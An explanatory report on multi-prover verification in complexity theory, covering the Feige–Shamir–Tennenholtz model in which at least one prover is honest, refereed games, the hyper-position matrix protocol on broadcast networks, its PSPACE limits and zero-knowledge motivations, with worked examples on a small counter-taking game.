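# Verification when at least one of several provers is honest

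## What it means to trust that one prover is honest

In theoretical computer science, a verifier is a party with limited computing power that must decide whether a statement is true. It can consult provers, which have far more computing power and can work out the answer themselves, but may lie. This report concerns a verifier that consults several provers and assumes only that at least one is honest, without knowing which. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz), presented at the CRYPTO conference in 1988 and published in 1990, introduced this setting.

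An honest prover is one that follows the strategy the protocol prescribes for it. A cheating prover may do anything, including staying silent, coordinating with other cheaters, or telling the truth until a lie is useful. Feige and colleagues also give the cheaters unlimited computing power, so they can break any cipher, forge any signature and work out every consequence of a lie before telling it. The verifier therefore cannot protect itself with cryptography. It has to rely on the honest prover to refute the others' false claims, without knowing which prover is honest.

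### How hard the questions are

How much a verifier can learn depends on how hard its question is. Computer scientists sort questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them, and four of these classes come up throughout the subject.

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The verifier can do only polynomial-time work. For example, given a map of towns and roads, it can find out without the provers' help whether a route leads from one town to another, by marking every town it can reach from the first.

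NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, or witness, that a polynomial-time verifier can check. One example is whether a map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding such a trip on every map, but anyone given the towns in order can check the trip quickly.

In the class co-NP, the "no" answers have short proofs instead. An example is the statement "this map has no such round trip". A single trip would refute it. Nobody knows a short way to prove it for every map, since going through all the possible orders of the towns takes far too long, and most researchers believe no short way exists.

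PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer using memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and co-NP. The standard example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that always ends after a polynomial number of moves. A written-out winning strategy must include a reply to everything the opponent might do. With ten possible moves at each of the opponent's thirty turns, that comes to 10³⁰ lines of play, which no verifier could read.

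### One prover that may lie

In an ordinary interactive proof, a verifier exchanges messages with a single prover it does not trust, then accepts or rejects the statement. Lecture notes from the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023) liken the exchange to a cross-examination in court. According to Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2007), a proof procedure should make it possible to prove true theorems and impossible to prove false ones. Because the verifier chooses its questions at random, an interactive proof meets these requirements only with high probability. The definition in Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* requires that an honest prover get a true statement accepted with probability above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and that no prover get a false one accepted with probability above 2⁻ⁿ.

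A well-known example shows how a weak verifier can catch a powerful liar. Suppose a prover claims that two diagrams show different networks, rather than the same network with its points relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one diagram at random, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which diagram it started from. A prover with unlimited power can always tell if the networks really differ, but it can only guess if they are the same, because the scrambled copy is equally likely to have come from either diagram. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

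In the same example, if the networks do differ but the prover maliciously gives wrong answers, the verifier rejects a true statement. Babai and colleagues point out that their definition allows dishonest provers to lose with large probability even when the statement is true. So when the verifier rejects, it cannot tell whether the statement is false or the prover misbehaved.

Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, state the single-prover guarantee for a verifier that wants a value f(x), which is 0 or 1. If the prover is honest, the verifier always outputs f(x). If the prover does anything else, then with probability at least 1 − ε the verifier outputs either f(x) or a special symbol that means "reject". A dishonest prover can therefore rarely make the verifier output a wrong value, though it can always prevent the verifier from learning f(x).

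### A majority of honest provers, or at least one

A verifier with several provers can compare their answers. Suppose that up to t of the n provers may cheat. If t is less than n/2, a majority vote is enough. With five provers and two cheaters, for example, the right answer wins by at least three to two. The verifier doesn't need to ask any further questions, however hard the original question was, because it never looks at the reasons for an answer. Feige and colleagues call this case "uninteresting" and set it aside.

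Feige and colleagues study what happens when t, the number of cheating provers, is at least n/2 but smaller than n, the total number of provers. With three cheaters among five provers, the vote can go three to two for the wrong answer, and with ninety-nine among a hundred it can go ninety-nine to one. The verifier therefore can't rely on a majority vote and must examine what the provers say. Research on distributed computing had long put similar limits on the number of faulty machines, notably in the problem of Byzantine agreement, where computers must settle on a common value although some of them send false messages. Feige and colleagues note the resemblance, but they also point out that the machines in Byzantine agreement need a consensus, whereas their verifier must determine whether a mathematical statement is true, which it lacks the computing power to do alone.

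The formal version uses the word "language" for a set L of inputs for which the correct answer is "yes", such as the set of all maps that allow a round trip. A language L is testable if some protocol gives the verifier the following guarantee, for every input x and every behaviour of the cheating provers:

- if x is in L, the verifier outputs "x is in L";
- if x is not in L, the verifier outputs "x is not in L".

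The guarantee can hold with certainty in the multi-oracle model, where several provers answer each question and at least one of the answers is correct. In the noisy-oracle model, which gave the 1988 work its title, it can hold only with overwhelming probability. There the verifier has one truthful prover, but an adversary blocks or alters many of the messages between them, and the verifier knows only that a reasonable share arrives intact. If the verifier asks the same question often enough, at least one of the answers will almost certainly be correct, as in the multi-oracle model. For example, if each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of arriving intact, the chance that none of a hundred does is about 3 in 100,000.

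The verifier also does not know which prover is honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), which applies the assumption to comparing machine-learning models, makes this condition precise. It numbers the two provers 0 and 1 and requires the protocol to work for both values of b, where prover b follows the rules and the other prover uses an arbitrary strategy. The verifier must use the same procedure in both cases. The abstract describes two provers "only one of which is honest", but the definition also covers two honest provers, because the arbitrary strategy may be the honest one. *Refereed delegation of computation* sets the same condition for cloud computing, where the client gets the correct answer "as long as even a single server is honest".

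The simplest protocol of Feige and colleagues shows how a verifier can use this assumption. The verifier sends the map to all the provers and asks for a round trip. An honest prover sends one if it exists and otherwise reports that there is none, while the cheaters can send anything. The verifier checks every list it receives and answers "yes" if any of them is a valid round trip, no matter who sent it. Otherwise it answers "no", since an honest prover would have sent a valid trip if one existed.

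The second inference is new. When at least one prover is honest, the absence of a proof settles a co-NP statement that has no known short proof. A verifier with a single untrusted prover learns nothing from that absence, because the prover may be withholding a proof. The verifier can also use this method to tell whether the two network diagrams differ, with one question and no coin tosses. It asks all the provers for a relabelling that turns one diagram into the other, and concludes that the networks differ if no valid one arrives.

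### Agreement, and the equal standing of "yes" and "no"

If all the provers give the same answer, that answer is correct, because at least one of them is honest. The verifier can accept it without further work, however hard the question was, and several of the protocols begin with this check. A cheater that gives a wrong answer has to contradict an honest prover, which the verifier can see, so the verifier needs to do more work only when the provers disagree.

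The definition of a testable language is also symmetric between "yes" and "no". A protocol that tests whether x is in L tests equally well whether x is outside L, since the verifier can swap its two outputs. Feige and colleagues observe that in their model "in no case does the verifier remain in state of doubt". The definition of an interactive proof lacks this symmetry. It guarantees that true statements have convincing proofs, but to get an equally reliable "no", the verifier needs a second protocol that proves the opposite statement.

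For a single prover, later theorems show that this second protocol exists. Babai and colleagues report the result, due to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir, that the languages with single-prover interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. An algorithm that decides a question within a given amount of memory also decides the opposite question, so a single prover can prove either answer to any question in the class. Establishing this symmetry for a single prover took a difficult theorem, whereas it is built into the setting with one honest prover among several.

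Under the definitions of Kol and Raz, a verifier with two provers, one of them honest, must output f(x) with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the other prover does. Outputting "reject" is no longer acceptable, so the verifier must meet this bound even if the dishonest prover refuses to cooperate or floods it with nonsense.

### When every prover lies

All of this depends on at least one prover being honest. If every prover lies, the definition guarantees nothing. Suppose the verifier asks two provers who wins a board game, and both say "black" when white has the winning strategy. Because the answers agree, the verifier stops and reports "black", with no sign that anything is wrong. This can happen even if the provers haven't conspired, since two that run the same faulty program can make the same mistake.

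A single-prover interactive proof is safer when no prover is honest, because its protection against false statements does not depend on honesty. *Towards a quantum-inspired proof for IP = PSPACE* (2019) includes this in its definition, which requires the verifier to reject a false statement with the stated probability whether or not the provers follow the protocol. A verifier can therefore choose between using a single untrusted prover, which may leave it without an answer but will rarely get it to accept a wrong one, and using several provers, which always gives it an answer but a worthless one if none of them was honest.

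### Two lawyers and two suspects

Feige and colleagues explained their assumption using the example of a court case. Two lawyers present conflicting views of the case to a judge. Both have spent a long time learning the details, but the judge has little time. The facts favour one lawyer's client, so that lawyer tries to make them clear, while the other tries to mislead the judge. The judge does not know which lawyer is being misleading and must use the lawyers' knowledge to work out the facts.

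In this story, the lawyer with the good case is honest out of self-interest, because the truth helps him. The formal model leaves motives out and assumes that one prover follows its prescribed strategy. This is a stronger condition, because a lawyer in the right might still prefer a misleading argument if he expected it to work better on the judge. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that protocols of this kind often seem to keep their guarantees when both provers are strategic and have opposing goals, and they cite real-world uses in which telling the truth benefits the prover. They offer this as an observation about practice, not as a theorem. AI debate is based on the same courtroom picture. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), two competing AIs argue over the correct solution to a problem to help a human judge.

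In the same year as the court-case model, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, also gave the verifier two powerful provers, but they trusted neither. They compared the provers to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi. The suspects may agree on any story beforehand, but the interrogator then questions them in separate rooms, and neither can hear what the other is asked. Here both provers argue for the same conclusion, and the verifier relies on their being unable to communicate during the questioning.

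Babai and colleagues describe one way to use the separation. The verifier asks the first prover all its questions, of which there are nᶜ for some constant c. It then asks the second prover one of these, chosen at random, and the second prover does not know what else the verifier has asked. If the first prover tailored even one answer to the other questions, the two replies differ with probability at least 1/nᶜ. After nᶜ⁺¹ repetitions, the probability that the cheating goes unnoticed is below e⁻ⁿ.

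Feige and colleagues named this work as their motivation but thought their own variant was more powerful. One honest prover let a verifier check every statement in PSPACE, while separating the provers did not seem to increase the kinds of statement it could check. They also contrasted their result with the belief at the time that a single untrusted prover could not convince a verifier of every statement in co-NP. Both expectations were wrong. A single untrusted prover suffices for PSPACE, and Babai and colleagues proved that two separated ones suffice for NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have witnesses that take exponential time to check.

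Even after these results, assuming an honest prover has one advantage, because both later theorems need a verifier that tosses coins. Without coins, untrusted provers can predict every question and could write out the whole conversation in advance, so the verifier can verify only what an ordinary written proof can, which is NP. The verifier of Feige and colleagues tosses no coins and can still decide every problem in PSPACE, by making provers that disagree play a game against each other.

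## Deciding who is right by making the provers play a game

The protocol that asks every prover for a round trip works for any question in NP if the verifier asks for a witness instead. For a question in co-NP, the verifier asks for a counterexample and swaps its two outputs. One round of messages is enough, even if n − 1 of the n provers cheat. A cheater may send an endless message, but the verifier can stop reading at the maximum witness length.

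A question in PSPACE, such as whether White can win a board game, may have no witness short enough for the verifier to read. But the verifier can follow one line of play from start to finish, and Feige and colleagues build their main protocols on this. When provers disagree about who wins, each must play the game for the side it claims will win.

### Two provers, one on each side

The simplest version has two provers on an addressable network. "Addressable" means the verifier has a separate line to each prover, so it knows who sent each message and can ask each one something different.

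A protocol for a single game covers all of PSPACE if the game is PSPACE-complete. This means that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any question in PSPACE into a starting position from which White wins exactly when the answer is "yes". In one such game, players take turns moving a token along the arrows in a diagram of points and arrows. A player who cannot move loses. Each move must take the token to a point it has not yet visited, so the game lasts at most as many moves as there are points. Chess on ever larger boards would not work, because a game can last for exponentially many moves.

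A much smaller game is enough to illustrate the protocols. A pile holds four counters. White moves first, the players take turns removing one or two counters, and whoever cannot move loses. A player facing one or two counters can win by taking them all. A player facing three cannot force a win, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. White can therefore win from four by taking one counter, which leaves three. The protocols never rely on the verifier working this out alone, although any verifier could.

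The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It sends both provers the starting position and asks who wins. If they agree, it reports their answer and stops.
2. If they disagree, it asks the prover that backed White for White's move. If it gets no legal move, it reports that Black wins.
3. It makes the move on the board, sends the new position to the prover that backed Black, and asks for Black's move. If it gets no legal move, it reports that White wins.
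4. It makes that move too and goes back to step 2.

With the pile of four, the honest prover backs White and takes one counter, leaving three. If the cheater, playing Black, then takes one, the honest prover takes the last two, the cheater has no legal move, and the verifier reports that White wins. If the cheater takes two instead, the honest prover takes the last one and White still wins.

The honest prover cannot lose, because it backs the side that has a winning strategy. On each of its turns, that side has a move that preserves the win whatever the opponent does next, and the honest prover has the computing power to find it. A cheater with equal computing power still loses, because it has to play the other side. The loser must therefore have given the wrong answer.

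The verifier only has to check that each move is legal, update the board and detect when a player cannot move. It doesn't have to judge whether a move was good, which it lacks the power to do. In a sixty-move game, it checks only those sixty moves. Kol and Raz credit Feige and colleagues with introducing this kind of protocol, now known as a refereed game.

### Removing cheaters one match at a time

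On an addressable network, the same idea works for any number of provers. The verifier asks all n of them who wins. If some say White and some say Black, it picks one prover from each side and has them play. It discards the loser and repeats this until the remaining provers agree.

An honest prover never loses a match, so every prover the verifier discards is a cheater. Each match removes one, and at most n − 1 of the n provers are cheaters, so the verifier needs at most n − 1 matches. With a hundred provers and a game of sixty moves, the matches take at most 99 × 60 = 5,940 moves in total.

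However, the verifier must not assume that the winner of a match is honest. Suppose three provers consider the pile of four. H is honest and backs White, C is a cheater that also backs White, and D is a cheater that backs Black. The verifier matches C with D first. C takes two counters, leaving two, and D takes both. Black wins this match, although White would win with correct play. The verifier can conclude only that C cheated, so it discards C and matches H with D. H takes one counter and goes on to win. Nehab and Teixeira (2022) point out in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* that the same trick causes trouble in tournaments among servers that disagree about a computation, because a dishonest party can back the correct result and then lose on purpose.

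Elimination also works when a match can go wrong by chance. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015) considers a verifier that tosses coins and so may misjudge which of two provers is honest. With m provers, the chance of error is kept to at most 1/(3m) in any match that involves an honest one. An honest prover takes part in at most m matches, so it survives all of them with probability at least 1 − m × 1/(3m) = 2/3. The result of a match between two cheaters doesn't matter, because only a cheater is eliminated.

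### When the answers are fixed in advance

Hirahara replaces the provers with oracles, in a narrower sense of the word than Feige and colleagues use. Each oracle is a fixed table of yes-or-no answers, so its answers cannot depend on earlier questions. At least one oracle answers every input correctly. For PSPACE-complete problems, Hirahara gives a deterministic verifier that determines which of two oracles to trust.

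His method needs a problem that is downward self-reducible, meaning that a polynomial-time procedure can answer any instance if it can look up the answers to smaller instances. In the pile game, a pile is won exactly when a permitted move leaves a lost pile, so the answer for four counters follows from the answers for three and two.

When the two oracles disagree about an instance, the verifier calculates the answer twice, once using each oracle's answers to the smaller instances. If both calculations give the same result, that result is correct, because one of them used only correct answers. The verifier then trusts the oracle whose answer for this instance matches the result. If the calculations give different results, the oracles must disagree about one of the smaller instances, so the verifier moves to that instance and repeats this.

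Suppose the honest oracle lists the pile of four as won and the false oracle lists it as lost. The false oracle must then list both three and two as won. The honest oracle lists three as lost, so the verifier moves to the pile of three. The false oracle now needs a move from three to a lost pile, and since it has already listed two as won, it must list one as lost. The honest oracle lists one as won, so the verifier moves to the pile of one. The only move from there empties the pile. If the false oracle lists the empty pile as lost, it contradicts its own claim that a pile of one is lost. If it lists the empty pile as won, the verifier can see that this is false, because an empty pile leaves no move.

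The instances shrink at every step, so the search ends after a polynomial number of steps. The verifier then takes the honest oracle's answer to the original question. Like the match between two provers, this search follows the disagreement instead of exploring every line of play, and the verifier only has to settle a case small enough to decide alone.

### Why unsigned messages break the elimination

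Both methods work only if the verifier knows which prover gave each answer, and on a broadcast network it doesn't. The verifier sends each question to all the provers at once and receives an unordered set of at most n unsigned replies. It can't discard a prover, because it can't recognise that prover's next message.

If the verifier asks H, C and D who wins from the pile of four, it receives "White", "White" and "Black". It then asks for White's move and receives two replies, one leaving three counters and one leaving two. H sent the first and C sent the second, but nothing in the replies shows this. The move that leaves three is the only winning one, so if the verifier drops it, Black will win from the pile of two. Feige and colleagues describe this form of sabotage, in which half the cheaters claim the right winner and then discredit the claim with bad moves.

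Keeping every move and following all the resulting games would take the verifier exponential time. If the provers return just two different moves at each position, a game of sixty moves has 2⁶⁰ lines of play, or about 10¹⁸. To stay within polynomial time, the verifier has to drop most of these lines without ever dropping the one that proves who wins.

### Playing on a matrix of positions

Feige and colleagues solve this by having the provers play many games at once, arranged in a matrix called a hyper-position. The matrix has at most n rows and n columns. Each entry is an ordinary position of the game, and the same player is to move in all of them. The matrix starts with a single entry, the initial position.

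At each step, the verifier sends the current matrix to all the provers. Each prover may reply with a hyper-move or with nothing. To make a hyper-move, a prover chooses one column of the matrix, writes it as a row, and makes a legal move in every entry. A prover cannot choose a column if any of its entries allows no legal move. The verifier discards illegal replies and stacks the legal ones as the rows of a new matrix, in which the other player is to move. The verifier does not need to know which prover sent which row, and the order of the rows doesn't matter.

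The provers no longer have fixed sides, so the same prover may send a hyper-move for White at one step and for Black at the next. A prover that sends a hyper-move in effect claims that the player whose turn it is can win, and one that stays silent in effect claims that this player will lose.

The play can end in two ways:

- **Agreement:** all n provers send a legal hyper-move. The verifier reports that the player whose turn it is wins.
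- **Resignation:** no prover sends a legal hyper-move. The verifier reports that the player whose turn it is loses.

If some provers move and others don't, the play continues with the new matrix.

When it is White's turn, after the opening steps, each row of the matrix is a hyper-move that some prover has just made for Black. Each column continues from one of the hyper-moves that provers made for White a turn earlier. A prover moving for White chooses which of White's earlier hyper-moves to build on, and must answer all of Black's replies to it. An honest prover can therefore avoid the bad moves that cheaters made for White by choosing a different column. A cheater moving for White must still answer any strong reply for Black, because every column includes an entry from every row. The same holds with the colours exchanged.

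### The pile of four, followed to the end

Suppose H, C and D now consider the pile of four on a broadcast network. H is honest, C and D are cheaters, and the verifier sees only unsigned replies. White is to move in the first matrix:

```
4
```

H takes one counter and sends the row (3). C takes two and sends (2), the bad move for the right side. D sends nothing, as though White could not win. Two of the three provers have moved, so the play continues. The verifier stacks the two rows, and Black is to move in both entries:

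```
3
2
```

This matrix has only one column, so any hyper-move for Black has to answer both piles. H sends nothing, because Black cannot win from the pile of three. C takes one counter from the first pile and two from the second, and sends (2, 0). D takes two from the first and one from the second, and sends (1, 1). White is to move in the next matrix:

```
2  0
1  1
```

The first column holds Black's two replies to the opening move that left three counters, and the second column holds Black's two replies to the opening move that left two. H chooses the first column, writes it as the row (2, 1), empties both piles and sends (0, 0). C chooses the same column but takes only one counter from each pile, and sends (1, 0). No prover can use the second column, because it contains an empty pile. D sends nothing. Black is to move in the last matrix:

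```
0  0
1  0
```

Each column contains an empty pile, so no legal hyper-move exists. Play ends by resignation on Black's turn, and the verifier reports that White wins. This is correct, although the verifier has not identified which of the three provers was honest.

The cheaters could only have shortened this play. If D had also sent a legal hyper-move at the first step, all three provers would have moved, and the verifier would have reported White at once by agreement. If C and D had stayed silent at the second step, the play would have ended there by resignation on Black's turn, again in favour of White.

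### Why the matrix always gives the right answer

In the proof, "won" and "lost" describe a position from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. From a won position, at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. From a lost position, every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

A matrix is column-dominated if some column contains only won positions, and row-dominated if some row contains only lost positions. It can't be both, because that column and row would share an entry, which would have to be both won and lost.

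The honest prover looks for a column of won positions. If there is one, it chooses that column and makes a winning move in every entry. Otherwise it sends nothing. Feige and colleagues prove two lemmas about what happens next.

**From a dominating column to a dominating row.** Suppose the current matrix has a column of won positions. The honest prover makes a winning move in every entry of that column, and each move leaves a position lost for the opponent. Its hyper-move is therefore a row of only lost positions. The verifier includes this row in the next matrix, so that matrix is row-dominated whatever the other provers send.

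**From a dominating row to a dominating column.** Suppose row j of the current matrix consists of lost positions. Whichever column a prover chooses, its entry in row j is a lost position, so any legal move from there gives the opponent a won position. This won position becomes the j-th entry of the prover's new row. The same is true of every legal hyper-move, including the cheaters', so column j of the next matrix consists entirely of won positions.

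The first matrix has only one entry, which is either won or lost, so it is dominated. The two kinds of domination then alternate. In the pile game, the matrix with the single entry 4 is column-dominated. The next is row-dominated by the 3, the two-by-two matrix after it is column-dominated by its first column (2, 1), and the last is row-dominated by its top row (0, 0).

The turn also passes to the other player at every step. If White wins the original game, the first matrix is column-dominated with White to move, the second is row-dominated with Black to move, and so on. At every step, the player to move wins the original game if the matrix is column-dominated and loses it if the matrix is row-dominated.

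Both endings therefore give the right result. In a column-dominated matrix, the honest prover always moves, so resignation is impossible. If all the provers move, the verifier correctly reports that the player whose turn it is wins. In a row-dominated matrix, the honest prover stays silent, so agreement is impossible. If the other provers also stay silent, the verifier correctly reports that the player whose turn it is loses.

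The play must also end. Each step makes one move in every entry that survives, so if the original game lasts at most m moves, no legal hyper-move remains after m steps. The play then ends by resignation if it has not already ended. The agreement rule therefore only saves time. A verifier that cannot tell whether two identical messages came from two provers could drop the rule, wait for resignation, and still get the right answer.

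### Why the matrix stays small

The new matrix has one row for each hyper-move the verifier receives, and the verifier receives at most one from each prover, so there are at most n rows. Each hyper-move contains one entry for each row of the old matrix, so the new matrix has as many columns as the old one had rows, which is at most n. The first matrix is one by one, and no later matrix can exceed n by n.

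With a hundred provers, the matrix never holds more than 10,000 positions, and a game of sixty moves requires at most sixty such matrices. With two provers, the matrix never grows. The play ends by agreement if both move and by resignation if neither does. It continues only when exactly one moves, and the new matrix then has a single entry. Feige and colleagues note that the hyper-game for two provers is in effect an ordinary game.

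The bound depends on each prover sending at most one reply to each question. If cheaters could send unlimited unsigned messages, they could add rows until the verifier ran out of time. The model prevents this by limiting the verifier to n replies.

Feige and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that a verifier can test any statement in PSPACE, even on a broadcast network, if the number of provers is polynomial in the length of the input and at least one is honest. The verifier uses no randomness, and its answer is certain. They also show that a verifier on a broadcast network can test nothing beyond PSPACE if the cheaters can hear the honest prover before they speak.

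### One truthful prover on a noisy line

In the noisy-oracle model, the verifier gets a correct reply only if its question reaches the one truthful prover intact and the answer gets past the adversary intact. If each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through intact, both get through one time in a hundred.

Feige and colleagues reduce this model to the broadcast model. The verifier asks each question many times and treats each reply as if it came from a different prover. If at least one reply is correct, the verifier has one honest prover among many. It can then play the hyper-game with the replies as hyper-moves, without needing to find out which reply was correct.

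If the chance of a correct reply is 1/p(n), where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial, Feige and colleagues have the verifier ask each question n · p(n) times. The probability that every reply is wrong is then at most

(1 − 1/p(n))^(n · p(n)) ≤ e⁻ⁿ,

provided that each repeat has at least this chance of success, whatever happened on the others.

Suppose that 1% of the replies are correct, that the verifier asks each question 1,000 times, and that the game takes 50 steps. The chance that a given step brings no correct reply is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The union bound then limits the chance of a failure anywhere in the game. It says that the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Here the sum is

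50 × 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0022,

so the verifier gets the right answer with a probability of at least 99.78%. On average only ten of the thousand replies at each step are correct.

Raising the number of repeats to 2,000 lowers the chance that a given step brings no correct reply to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, and the error bound for the whole game to about one in ten million. It also makes the matrix larger, because each reply now counts as a prover. The matrix can have up to a million positions with 1,000 replies and up to four million with 2,000. Its size is polynomial in the number of repeats, so the verifier stays within polynomial time as long as the chance of a correct reply does not shrink too fast. If that chance were 2⁻ⁿ, the verifier would have to repeat each question about 2ⁿ times.

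The repeats help only if the noise leaves every question some chance of a correct reply, because a single step without one can reverse the result. Suppose the adversary blocks every correct reply to the opening question about the pile of four, and lets through only the move that leaves two counters. The next matrix has the single entry 2, with Black to move. If the truthful prover's later messages arrive intact, they help to produce the wrong result. Its strategy requires it to make a winning move whenever one exists, so it takes both counters for Black. White cannot move from the empty pile, and the verifier reports that Black wins. A line that carries 99% of all messages can therefore mislead the verifier if it blocks every correct reply to one decisive question. If every question has a 1% chance of a correct reply, the line misleads the verifier only with small probability.

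## What these protocols cannot verify, and what they need not reveal

The hyper-game lets a verifier on a broadcast network test any statement in PSPACE without tossing a coin. Theorem 2 of Feige and colleagues shows that even secret coin tosses do not let a polynomial-time verifier test anything outside PSPACE if the cheaters see the honest prover's message in each round before choosing their own. This limit holds even when the verifier faces only one cheater. In single-prover proofs, by contrast, coins are what make the proofs so powerful.

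### Counting coin tosses in a tree

The proof shows that an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute, without the provers, whatever the verifier could have learned from them. In any protocol that tests a language L, the verifier runs for at most p(n) steps on an input x of length n, where p is some polynomial. It therefore tosses at most p(n) coins and exchanges messages of at most p(n) bits. A string of p(n) bits can record all its coin tosses, and there are 2^p(n) such strings.

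Feige and colleagues arrange all possible conversations in a tree. In each round, the verifier sends a message, then prover O₁ argues that x is in L, and then prover O₂ argues that it is not. The tree has a branch for every message anyone could send, including nonsense, because an algorithm with polynomial memory cannot determine which messages would make sense to a prover with unlimited power. Each leaf is a finished conversation, and its value is the number of coin strings that would make the verifier send exactly the verifier messages on that path and then output "x is in L".

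The algorithm works out the value of every other point in the tree from the branches below it:

- where O₁ moves, it takes the largest value, because O₁ wants the verifier to say "yes";
- where O₂ moves, it takes the smallest;
- where the verifier moves, it adds the values up.

Adding is right for the verifier because each coin string leads it to send one particular message, so each string belongs to exactly one branch. A message that the verifier would never send matches no coin strings and contributes zero. The provers see the message but not the coins, so they must give the same reply for every matching string.

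Suppose the verifier tosses three coins and asks a single question. It sends message a on four of the eight possible coin strings and message b on the other four. Each prover has two possible replies.

| Verifier's message | O₁'s reply | Leaf values for O₂'s two replies | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | first | 4, 1 | 1 |
| a | second | 4, 3 | 3 |
| b | first | 4, 4 | 4 |
| b | second | 2, 0 | 0 |

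O₁'s best reply after message a is its second, worth 3, and its best reply after b is its first, worth 4. The value at the root is 3 + 4 = 7, so under best play the verifier outputs "yes" on seven of the eight coin strings.

The theorem follows from comparing the root's value with 2^(p(n)−1), half the number of coin strings. If x is in L, the honest prover plays O₁ and the adversary plays O₂. O₁ moves first in the tree and O₂ sees its message, as the theorem assumes. Since the protocol works, the honest prover has a strategy that makes the verifier accept on nearly all the strings, whatever O₂ does, so the root's value is above 2^(p(n)−1).

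If x is not in L, the honest prover plays O₂. In the tree, unlike on the real network, it sees the adversary's message before replying. It can ignore this advantage and follow its usual strategy, under which the verifier outputs "yes" on at most a few strings. The root's value is therefore below half, so the algorithm can determine the answer.

The tree is too large to store, but a depth-first search only needs to keep one path in memory at a time. The search follows a path down to a leaf, records the value, then backs up to the last point with an untried branch and erases what it no longer needs. To value a leaf, it runs the verifier's program on every coin string in turn, reusing the same memory each time. For each point on the current path, it stores the message it is trying and a running count. A path has about 3p(n) points, so the total memory is proportional to p(n)². When p(n) = 100,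 about 60,000 bits are enough, even though the tree can have roughly 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ leaves. The search would be impractically slow, but PSPACE sets no limit on time.

The same limit applies to many games in which both players have the same information. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys results on games of polynomial length in which both players see every move. A referee of such games can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. This remains true if one player moves at random, or if the players encode their moves so that the referee reads only a fixed number of bits.

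### The last word

The proof depends on the cheaters speaking last. Feige and colleagues point out that if the honest prover always speaks last, and the verifier knows this, the verifier can test any assertion. It asks every prover for one bit and computes the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. A result of 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". The honest prover waits for the others and then sends whichever bit makes the result correct.

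For example, if three cheaters send 1, 0 and 1, their exclusive-or is 0. If the right answer is "yes", the honest prover sends 1 and the verifier reports 1. If it is "no", the honest prover sends 0. The order of the messages doesn't affect the result, so the method works even with unsigned replies. It also works for a question of any difficulty, provided the honest prover knows the answer. But a single cheater that could change its bit after the honest prover replies would reverse the result every time.

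The tree cannot represent this protocol because O₁ always moves before O₂ in the tree. O₂ can therefore choose the bit that makes the exclusive-or 0, so the root's value is 0 whether or not x is in L. The step for x in L fails because the honest prover, playing O₁, no longer sees the adversary's bit.

Neither argument applies on an addressable network, where no prover hears the others. The honest prover cannot correct a bit it hasn't seen, and the cheaters cannot adapt to what the honest prover said. Feige and colleagues left open whether a randomised verifier could test any language not known to be in PSPACE. They thought addressable provers and private coins offered the best chance.

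According to Kol and Raz, Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that a verifier who privately questions two provers arguing opposite sides can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round of questions and answers. With polynomially many rounds, the verifier can decide exactly the problems in EXP, which are those solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger.

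EXP includes questions that the earlier protocols could not handle, such as who wins at chess on ever larger boards. A single game can be too long for the verifier to follow, but the number of positions is only exponential, so a computer with exponential time can work through them all.

The verifier needs private coins to decide every problem in EXP, unless PSPACE and EXP are equal. Gutoski and Wu (2010), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, consider a verifier that sends only fresh random bits and uses no other randomness. Its questions to one prover don't depend on what the other has said, so it could just as well finish its conversation with one prover before starting on the other. Gutoski and Wu prove that a conversation in two such stages can decide only problems in PSPACE. With a single prover, the verifier can decide the same problems whether its coins are public or private.

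The verifier also needs to ask questions. *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (Ghosh and Watrous, 2020) explains that the verifier can decide much less in a one-turn game, where each prover submits one written argument. A randomised polynomial-time computer that could look up the answers to NP questions could solve every problem decidable this way, and most researchers think the problems such a computer can solve fall far short of PSPACE. The one-round game of Feige and Kilian has two turns, a question and a reply.

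### Learning the answer and nothing else

A protocol can also reveal more than the verifier needs. In the simplest protocol for NP, the honest prover shows that a map allows a round trip through every town by sending the complete route. The verifier needed only a "yes" or "no", but it now has a route it could pass on to anyone. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) used this example to motivate zero-knowledge proofs, which convey nothing beyond the correctness of the statement.

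Feige and colleagues use their courtroom example again to explain why a prover might want to keep its evidence secret. A defendant has a perfect alibi because he spent the night of the murder with the judge's wife. His lawyer wants to convince the judge that the alibi exists without saying what it is.

The formal definition relies on a simulator, a polynomial-time program that imitates the conversation without the prover's help. If the verifier cannot tell the imitation from the real conversation, it has learned nothing it could not have produced alone. Feige and colleagues give their simulator only the answer to the question, since the verifier is supposed to learn that anyway. The simulator must then produce a convincing conversation for every polynomial-time strategy a dishonest verifier might use.

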